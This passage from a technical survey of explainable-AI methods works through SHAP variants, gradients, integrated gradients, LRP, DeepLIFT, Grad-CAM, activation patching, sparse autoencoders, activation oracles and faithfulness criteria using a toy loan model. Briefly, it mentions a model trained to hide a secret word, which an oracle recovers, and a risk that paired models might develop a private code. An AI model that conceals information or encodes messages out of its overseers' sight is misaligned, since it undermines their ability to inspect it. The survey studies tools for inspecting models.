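The default version gives income three times as much credit as debt only because the tree splits on income first. The counts at the debt split reflect the correlation between the two features, but the counts at the income split don't. As a result, the default version estimates 0.5 when only debt is known, although 80% of applicants with low debt have high income and the true conditional expectation is 0.8. If the tree split on debt first, it would make the same decisions, but income would get 0.15 and debt 0.45. The interventional version gives both features 0.30 in either tree but, like other marginal Shapley values, can rely on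 impossible inputs.

### Gradients and saturation

Developers train neural networks with gradients and can use the same calculation to explain an output. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output f changes when feature i changes slightly. For an image, this gives a number for each pixel, and people display these numbers as a "saliency map". Words cannot change slightly, so for text the method uses the gradient with respect to the words' embeddings. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026), which tests explanation methods on language models that answer yes or no, uses the gradient of the difference between the scores for the two answers. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives "gradient × input", which in a linear model is the feature's weight times its value.

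Gradients require a model whose output changes gradually. The bank's artificial neuron jumps from 0 to 1 when the sum of its inputs passes 1.5, so its gradient is 0 for every applicant. The formula f = a × b gives the same eight decisions, but its gradient at (1,1,1) is 1 for income and 1 for debt.

A gradient can also be zero because the output has saturated, meaning that it has stopped rising. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

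f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient explanation gives x no credit, although f would be 0 if x were 0. This breaks a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature should get a score other than zero.

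The zero gradient at x = 2 correctly shows that a small change in x would not affect the output. It misleads only a reader who wants to know why the output is 1 instead of 0. Occlusion answers that question correctly here, because setting x to 0 lowers the output to 0, but it still fails when features can substitute for each other.

Gradients also become noisy in large networks. One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. This reduces the noise but does not help with saturation if the output is flat for all the copies.

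### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line from x′ to x. Software approximates it by averaging the gradients at points on that line. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

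For the loan model f = ab with a baseline of all zeros, the line to (1,1,1) runs through the points (α, α, α). The gradient for income is b, which equals α at each point and averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1, so income gets a score of 1/2. Debt also gets 1/2, and the postcode gets 0. The scores sum to 1, the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline. Integrated gradients scores always sum to this difference, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call "completeness".

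As with baseline Shapley values, the result depends on the baseline, and a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of 0. A black image is a common baseline for images, but it gives every black pixel in the input a score of 0, even if the darkness of that area affected the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, which helps but usually leaves many candidates.

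The attribution also depends on points between the baseline and the input that may not correspond to any real case. In the loan data, for example, no applicant has an income of 0.3. Suppose the bank replaced f = ab with f = a²b, which gives the same output for all eight applicants. The gradients would then be 2ab and a², so income would get 2/3 and debt would get 1/3. The attribution changes because the two formulas differ at the fractional values that the line from the baseline to the input passes through.

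Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, integrated gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable features equally. Shapley values, which average over several paths, also treat these features equally but can assign credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

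### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share of the output, called relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. The rules for dividing relevance are designed to keep the total constant from layer to layer.

To apply LRP to the bank's neuron, one can replace its sudden jump with ReLU(a + b − 1), which gives the same eight decisions. For the approved applicant, income and debt each contribute 1 and the constant contributes −1, and LRP's basic rule assigns these contributions as relevance scores. Gradient × input gives the same scores for the two features. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the original LRP rules are equivalent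 to gradient × input up to a scaling factor, apart from adjustments for numerical stability. These rules therefore have the same problem with saturation as gradient × input.

DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input, which serves as a baseline. It runs the network on both inputs, records every activation, and replaces each unit's gradient with the ratio Δy/Δx, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. With a reference applicant whose values are all zero, the sum a + b − 1 rises from −1 to 1 and the neuron's output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2. Income and debt each changed by 1 and get 1/2 each, and the constant gets nothing because it didn't change. In the saturation example, the ratio is also 1/2, and x gets 2 × 1/2 = 1.

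*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proved that this basic version of DeepLIFT, the Rescale rule, amounts to applying integrated gradients separately at each layer. Combining the layers can give different scores for networks with the same output, because the chain rule that holds for gradients doesn't generally hold for these ratios. For example, ReLU(x − 1 − y) and ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − y) have the same output for all non-negative inputs. At x = 3 and y = 1, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives x and y scores of 3/2 and −1/2 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 3/2 and −1/2 in both.

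DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect because it violates a requirement they call implementation invariance. Someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output might disagree, since the two networks compute it differently.

The Rescale rule can also miss a relevant feature. If a network computes the smaller of two inputs using subtraction and a ReLU, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller one. To approximate Shapley values more closely, Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule called RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

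Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that the original LRP rules don't handle well. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists rules for these operations. When a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, gradient × input counts the product twice. In the loan model f = ab, it gives 1 to income and 1 to debt for an output of 1. The "half-rule" halves both scores, giving 1/2 to each. Two other rules hold constant the attention weights and the number by which a normalisation layer divides its input.

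Another rule, for smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU, replaces the function's gradient with its output divided by its input, which is the average slope between zero and the current input. At an input of −1, GELU's gradient is about −0.08 and this average slope is about 0.16, so the two can differ in sign. Programmers can implement all these rules by marking some numbers as constants before running ordinary backpropagation. But if the attention weights are marked as constants, words that affected the output only by changing those weights get no credit.

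### Grad-CAM and attention weights

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process images through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in a layer produces a feature map, a grid that shows how strongly its pattern appears at each location. Grad-CAM reads the maps of the last convolutional layer and computes

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ),

where Aᵏ is the k-th map and wₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all locations. Suppose the class is "zebra", and a stripe detector has a weight of 0.8 and a grass detector a weight of −0.3. At a location where their activations are 5 and 2, the heatmap shows 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. Negative totals become 0, so the heatmap shows only evidence for the class.

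The last convolutional layer is the usual choice because, according to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), people expect it to best balance meaningful patterns and precise locations. The heatmap is still coarse. With a 7 by 7 grid and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM also uses one weight per map, so it treats a detector as equally important everywhere in the image.

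Attention weights can be read from a single run of a transformer, but researchers dispute whether they explain the model's outputs at all. Each attention head builds a new vector for a token by averaging vectors from other tokens, and the attention weights, which sum to 1, determine how much each one counts. One reason for the dispute is that a token's effect on the average depends on the contents of its vector as well as its weight. If two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and contribute values of 0 and 10, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Another reason is that later layers may not use the average.

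### Changing activations

The methods so far mostly score parts of the input. Another group, developed largely for language models, examines parts of the network itself. Some of these methods change an activation and observe the effect on the output. Others only read the network's state, and some do both.

| Method | What it reads | What it produces | Does it intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | activations on two inputs | the effect of swapping one component's activation | yes |
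| Attribution patching, RelP | the same, plus gradients or relevance | an estimate of that effect | no |
| Logit lens | an activation and the output matrix | likely next words | no |
| Sparse autoencoder | an activation | a few active features | only if someone then edits a feature |
| Circuit tracing | activations of a replacement model | a graph of features | to check the graph |
| Activation oracle | activations and a question | an answer in words | no |
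| Natural-language autoencoder | one activation | a description in words | only if someone edits the description |

In activation patching, one runs the model on an original input x and on a second input x′, then reruns it on x with one component's activation copied from the run on x′. If n is the component and L measures the output, its effect is the average over many pairs of

L(x with n set to n(x′)) − L(x).

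Jafari and colleagues used sentences such as "After Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". A second input swaps the names, so it should continue with "Ben". L is the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Ben". If copying one attention head's activation from the second run into the first sharply lowers L, that head carries information that the model uses to choose the name.

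Patching gives direct evidence about cause and effect, but the evidence depends on the pairs of inputs. Components that react to the shop or the book would show no effect, because those are the same in both sentences. Like occlusion, patching can miss a component when a second one can do the same job.

Patching every component of a large model separately requires a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once as

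(n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n,

the change in activation times the gradient at the original input. This assumes that the output changes along a straight line. Take the loan neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) and patch the sum inside it. For the approved applicant, copying the sum from an applicant of all zeros changes it from 1 to −1 and lowers the output by 1. Attribution patching predicts −2 × 1 = −2. In the opposite direction, patching raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient starts at 0, so the prediction is 0.

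Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with the coefficients from LRP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as computing the gradient through a replacement model that gives the same outputs but passes gradients back differently. Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 sentence pairs in eight models. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP did better in all eight models, with the largest gains in the feed-forward layers and in the running total that each layer adds to.

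This is strong evidence that the LRP rules improve the estimate on this task. But all the sentences came from three templates, and a high correlation can show that the estimates have the right pattern without showing that they are the right size. RelP is also still a straight-line estimate. On the loan neuron, LRP's coefficient for the ReLU equals the ReLU's gradient, so RelP makes the same two errors as attribution patching.

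### Reading activations

Methods that only read activations can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Suppose the bank's network had an extra unit that copied the applicant's postcode and had zero weight on the output. Reading that unit would reveal the postcode, but patching it would never change a decision.

The logit lens is one of the simplest methods that use a model's internals. In a transformer, every layer adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix, which turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix after an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It assumes that earlier layers already represent words in the form that the last layer uses. Tuned variants relax this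 assumption by learning a correction for each layer. Both versions produce a list of single tokens, which may not be enough to express a plan or a relation between two people.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the value −0.5 for both the second and the third concept, so it doesn't distinguish them.

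A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions instead. It is a small network that converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths zᵢ, most of them zero, and rebuilds h from them. Training minimises

‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and no strength is negative. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding h and the second penalizes using many features at once. In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder with three features could represent each concept by one active feature.

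Šekrst and Geld (2026) emphasise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this formula requires the features to make sense to people. Researchers, or a language model they use, name a feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is most active. They can test the name by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. But a name can pass this test even if it describes something that only accompanies what activates the feature. If a feature responds to Texas and most of the test passages about Texas mention cattle, the name "cattle" will predict the feature's activity well until the texts change. An autoencoder can also lack a feature for the concept an investigator needs.

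### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing links such features to explain how the model produced a particular output. Researchers first train a replacement model, in which a "cross-layer transcoder" approximates parts of the original network using sparse features. They then run it on a prompt and draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

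Šekrst and Geld describe an example from 2025 in which researchers asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a feature for "Texas" becoming active before the model answered "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature in the original model with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about that step, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

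The replacement model is a surrogate and, like the surrogates for the loan model, it can match the original's outputs in every test and still work differently inside. The Dallas experiment reduces this worry because the researchers measured the effect in the original model, but the features they changed still came from the replacement. Šekrst and Geld also object that such graphs take a lot of human effort for each prompt.

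### Describing activations in words

Activation oracles try to avoid this effort by letting investigators ask questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a language model to take another model's activations as part of its prompt. The prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

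h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives v the same length as h. If v is (3, 4) and h has length 10, the method adds (6, 8). The oracle can therefore use the direction of the activation but not its original length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about instructions the model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then used the oracles on models with additional training, including one that gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle had to name the word from activations alone, although it had never seen activations from a model trained in this way. The approach assumes that skill on questions with known answers carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

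*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of activation oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also reports that the confidence an oracle expresses in words gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct.

Natural-language autoencoders learn to explain activations in text without needing examples that have known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so the verbalizer learns to write texts that contain the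 information needed to rebuild the activation.

This objective alone would allow the two copies to use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries of the text that led to each activation, and then penalize the verbalizer for moving far from the style of those summaries. They measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Training on the summaries alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

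The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking whether a single claim was true.

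Researchers also tested descriptions by intervening on the model. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

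Šekrst and Geld accept that this kind of experiment shows a causal link, but argue that it doesn't show what the activation represents. The added difference may act on the model much as a new instruction in the prompt would. Their main objection is to the training objective, because a text can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. A label such as "the activation that usually occurs before rabbit rhymes" might allow a good reconstruction whether or not the model was planning anything.

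Some evidence suggests that the descriptions contain more about a text than a model readily reports. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B was asked to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations evidently contain information about these traits, but testing whether Qwen uses that information when it writes would require changing the activations.

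## Three distinctions behind the two labels

Surveys disagree about what "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" mean. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) distinguishes them only by coverage, so a model-agnostic method can explain any type of model and a model-specific method only one type. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) adds that model-agnostic methods cannot access a model's internal structure. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses "portability" for how much a method depends on access to a model's internals, which seems to equate needing less access with working on more models.

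The labels "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" combine three questions: what access a method needs, how many kinds of model it covers, and whether its result depends only on the model's input-output function or also on how the model is built. The answers often go together, but several of the methods described so far are exceptions, so one answer does not determine the others.

### Access

At minimum, a model returns a label, such as "approve" or "reject", which is all that anchors and counterfactual search need. Many models also return a score, which carries more information. Suppose a new version of the loan model approves everyone who scores above 0.5. It gives an applicant a score of 0.95, but would give her 0.60 if her income were low. Occlusion gives income 0.35 if it uses scores, but 0 if it uses labels, because the bank would approve her either way.

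For a language model, the equivalent of a score is the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all these probabilities. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), some commercial services reveal them only for the few most likely tokens, and others reveal none. An investigator can estimate hidden probabilities by repeating the prompt and counting the answers. With 100 repetitions, the estimate for an answer with a probability of 1/2 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, but an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually not appear.

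Gradients, activations and parameters require deeper access. Someone who has the parameters and can run the model can compute all the rest. Someone who has only precise scores can still approximate a gradient. For the formula f = a × b at (1,1,1), raising income from 1 to 1.01 raises the output from 1 to 1.01, and dividing the change in output by the change in income gives the gradient, 1. This takes one extra query per feature. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calls, so approximating them for an image of 100 by 100 pixels would take at least 200,000 queries. The approximation also fails for text, because nobody can change a word's embedding slightly by editing a prompt.

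Many authors divide access into black, grey and white boxes, but they define these levels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for limited internal information, such as embeddings, activations or token probabilities, and "white-box" for full access, including gradients and the ability to train the model further. It adds "de facto white-box" access, in which an investigator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same three levels. It also notes that token probabilities can reveal architectural details, such as the size of a model's internal layers, so limited access sometimes reveals more than the developer intended.

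*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not to model internals. A company that deploys another developer's model has this kind of access and could not read the model's activations. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses "gray-box" for methods that read part of a network's intermediate output, such as DeepRED, which extracts decision trees layer by layer.

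"White-box" can also describe a surrogate model that people can read. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, classes LIME's linear model as a "white-box surrogate" in this sense, even though fitting it takes only queries to the model being explained.

### Coverage

LIME can reasonably be called model-agnostic. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to random forests, support vector machines, neural networks, linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Grad-CAM, at the other extreme, needs the feature maps of a convolutional network.

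Integrated gradients lies between them. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists it beside Grad-CAM among the "architecture-specific" methods, but it doesn't depend on a particular architecture, only on a continuous function with a gradient at almost every point. Sundararajan and colleagues used it on networks with very different structures, which recognised objects, graded eye disease, classified questions, translated English into German and screened molecules. It does not work on the bank's decision tree, because the tree's output changes only in jumps.

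Asking a language model for its reasons is the opposite case, because it requires minimal access but works on few kinds of model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box audits "model agnostic" because they do not look at a system's inner workings. The term fits an audit that compares decisions on pairs of applicants, which would work on a decision tree, a neural network or a bank clerk. An audit that relied on the system's own account of its decisions would also be black-box, but it would work only on systems that can give such an account, so it could not be used on the loan model.

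### What determines the result

A method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same explanation for any two models whose outputs match on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. The method's result then depends only on the function the model computes. Integrated gradients treats ab and a²b differently, but this doesn't violate the requirement because the two formulas agree when a is 0 or 1 and differ at fractional values.

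*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy this requirement, which DeepLIFT and LRP violate. SmoothGrad uses gradients and SHAP does not, so methods that satisfy the requirement can differ in the access to the model they need.

Trees show most clearly why it doesn't. TreeSHAP's interventional version and its original default, the path-dependent version, both use the tree's structure, but the interventional version calculates marginal Shapley values, which depend only on the function. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) distinguishes each method's value function from the way the method estimates it, and shows that KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP estimate the same expectation. If KernelSHAP queries the model for every coalition, with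 the 100 training applicants as background data, it gives income and debt 0.30 each, as interventional TreeSHAP did, without using the tree's structure.

By contrast, the path-dependent version's scores of 0.45 and 0.15 depended on which feature the tree split on first. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed a more general example with two trees that compute the same function and fit the data about equally well. The path-dependent version ranks the features differently in the two trees for a substantial share of inputs. Filom and colleagues note that lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, so such a difference could change the reason a lender gives an applicant.

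Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, proved that path-dependent values can still differ from the marginal Shapley values even with unlimited data. In the loan example, a million applicants in the same proportions would still give 0.45 instead of 0.30. The path-dependent and interventional versions therefore measure different quantities, and users can't tell from the name "TreeSHAP" which one they have received. Liu and colleagues report that the widely used libraries XGBoost and LightGBM contain the path-dependent version, whereas the SHAP software had made the interventional version its default by the time Filom and colleagues wrote.

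Filom and colleagues also derived a formula for trees in which every split at a given depth uses the same feature and threshold, as in the CatBoost library. The formula calculates marginal Shapley values from the model's internal parameters, without background data. It is about as model-specific as a method can be in its access and coverage, but the function determines the values it calculates.

With LRP, the way a network is built can drastically change the explanation. Suppose the bank's network has one extra unit that adds 99 for the applicant's postcode and another that subtracts 99 for it. The two cancel, so the postcode still has no effect on any decision. One version of LRP passes relevance back only through positive contributions. For the approved applicant, these are 1 for income, 1 for debt and 99 for the postcode, so the postcode receives 98% of the relevance even though its gradient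 is 0. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) shows the same effect in VGG19, an image-recognition network. In that test, the network was set up so that some regions of the image could not influence the output. Adding a layer whose extra contributions cancelled out did not change the outputs, but this version of LRP then assigned nearly all the relevance to those regions.

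### Ten methods and three questions

The table gives the answers for ten methods. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the last column assumes that the settings and background data stay the same and ignores sampling noise.

| Method | Access it needs | Models it covers | Does the function alone determine the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | labels | any classifier | yes |
| LIME | labels or scores | any | yes |
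| KernelSHAP | labels or scores | any | yes |
| Asking for reasons | answers in text | models that answer in words | yes |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | continuous models with gradients almost everywhere | yes |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | tree structure | trees and sums of trees | yes |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | tree structure and branch counts | trees and sums of trees | no |
| LRP | parameters and activations | neural networks, with rules for each operation | no |
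| Grad-CAM | activations and gradients | convolutional networks | no |
| Activation patching | reading and changing activations | neural networks | no |

All the query-only methods have "yes" in the last column, because a method that uses only outputs cannot distinguish two models with the same outputs. Integrated gradients and interventional TreeSHAP also have "yes", although they are not query-only.

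The "yes" for asking a model for its reasons depends on counting a language model's replies to questions about itself as part of its function. Two models with identical outputs would give identical reasons, but two that match only in their loan decisions might explain those decisions quite differently.

Activation patching necessarily depends on a model's internals because it measures the effect of one component, and the function from inputs to outputs has no components. Which attention head carries a name, for example, is a question about how the network is built, so someone with query-only access cannot answer it.

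### A surrogate tree explained by TreeSHAP

Some procedures combine both kinds of method, so the table's columns have to describe two models instead of one. If the bank uses a neural network, TreeSHAP cannot be applied to it directly. Liu and colleagues describe a workaround that records the network's outputs for many applicants, fits a surrogate tree to them, and applies a tree algorithm to the surrogate. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) describes a similar procedure. Such a procedure works on any model because it only needs to query it, although the tree algorithm relies on the surrogate's structure.

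The second step is exact only for the surrogate. For example, the surrogate "approve if income is high" agrees with the loan model on six of the eight applicants. If each feature independently equals 1 with probability 1/2, the surrogate's exact Shapley values for (1,1,1) are 1/2 for income and 0 for debt. These values have no sampling noise, but they miss debt, which is half of the bank's rule. Liu and colleagues warn that the extra approximation can cause problems when the calculation uses inputs outside the range of the data. A surrogate that learned only from real applicants may differ from the network on the mixed cases that Shapley values require, even if the two agree on every real applicant.

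Path-dependent TreeSHAP would add another problem. Two surrogate trees could both imitate the network perfectly, but if one split on income first and the other on debt, they would assign 0.45 and 0.15 to the two features in opposite orders. This difference would come from the procedure that fitted the surrogates and would not reflect how the network was built, since the network has no splits.

### What a comparison compares

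*Transparent AI* (2025) states that model-specific techniques are "generally more precise" than model-agnostic ones. Whether this is true depends on which methods one compares and what they are supposed to measure.

Interventional TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are algorithms for the same quantity, marginal Shapley values. In a comparison of the two, "more precise" means a smaller error in estimating those values, which an experiment can measure. Using the tree's structure gives TreeSHAP a limited advantage, because KernelSHAP's estimates approach the same values as the number of samples increases.

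When features are correlated, KernelSHAP and path-dependent TreeSHAP compute different quantities. Suppose the exact value of KernelSHAP's quantity for income is 0.30, and KernelSHAP, run with a limited number of samples, gives anything from 0.27 to 0.33, while path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 0.45 every time. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, an advantage that Lundberg and colleagues emphasised for exact tree explanations, but it is further from 0.30 on every run. That gap is an error only if the user wanted the quantity KernelSHAP estimates. Measuring the noise cannot settle this, so the user has to decide what the explanation should describe.

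Other claims are about access rather than any particular method. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access allows far more scrutiny than black-box access. An investigator who can read a model's internals can normally also query it, so she can use every query-only method as well as those that need the internals. This does not imply that LRP describes a given network more faithfully than KernelSHAP does.

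## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Judging whether LRP or KernelSHAP describes a network more faithfully requires a standard for comparing an explanation with a model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in research on language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can differ across tasks and models.

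### Faithful or merely convincing

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the bank switched to a model that rejects everyone from one postcode, but its rejection letters still cited high debt. Applicants with large debts would probably believe the letters. Lyu and colleagues point to studies of credit, college admission and recidivism prediction in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

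Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations written by people. The generator learns to write what a person would write, and nothing ensures that this matches how the model decided. They think the worst case may be one where a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

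They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with reasons supplied by human annotators doesn't help either, since those reasons describe how someone should do the task, and a model that makes mistakes may do it differently. This objection applies to the experiment in which participants divided $5 among three men much as SHAP did. Jacovi and Goldberg list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness. (The objection is weaker for models that people can read, such as the small regressions and trees on which Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME.)

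An explanation that helps people make better decisions may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve. But the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its outputs. Their paper *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and argues that pursuing plausibility in explanations is an ethical issue.

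### Behaviour and internal computation

"Reasoning process" can refer to a model's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, or to the steps by which it computes those outputs. The explanation "the model checks income, and looks at debt only if income is high" is true of a loan tree that splits on income first, but false of the artificial neuron, which adds income and debt before comparing the sum with 1.5. Yet the two models make the same decision for all eight applicants, and the explanation "the model approves if income is high and debt is low" is true of both.

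Many tests of faithfulness ignore this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, without endorsing, three assumptions behind such tests. One, the "model assumption", is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this were true, faithfulness to behaviour and faithfulness to the internal computation would be the same. The tree and the neuron are a counterexample, at least if "reasoning" means the steps of the computation.

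The model assumption underlies judging a surrogate by how often it agrees with the model. It also underlies tests in which someone sees an explanation and then predicts the model's outputs, as in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. These are reasonable tests of faithfulness to behaviour, but they do not show that the model computes its outputs the way the explanation describes.

Under the "prediction assumption", a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so a method that explains similar cases differently must be unfaithful. The loan model is a counterexample to this too. It rejects applicants (1,0,1) and (0,0,1), who differ only in income. The first needs only a lower debt to be approved, while the second also needs a higher income, so a correct explanation of what would change the decision must be different for each.

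The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Researchers who test an attribution by deleting the highest-scoring words rely on it. The assumption fails for any rule that requires two conditions at once, including the bank's rule.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and anyone who looks hard enough can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For instance, the linear surrogate for the loan model is poor over all eight applicants but very accurate for single changes to one of them.

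### Three ways to score an explanation

Measuring how faithful an explanation is requires a formula, and the common formulas can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) illustrates this with three of them. In each, s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of approval.

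Infidelity measures how well a list of attributions φ predicts changes in the score:

INFD(φ) = E[(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here I is a change subtracted from the input, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. The product φ · I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and sums the results to give the predicted fall in the score. The square bracket contains the actual fall. Lower infidelity means greater faithfulness.

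The other two formulas apply to a rationale R, a set of features that an explanation picks out as important:

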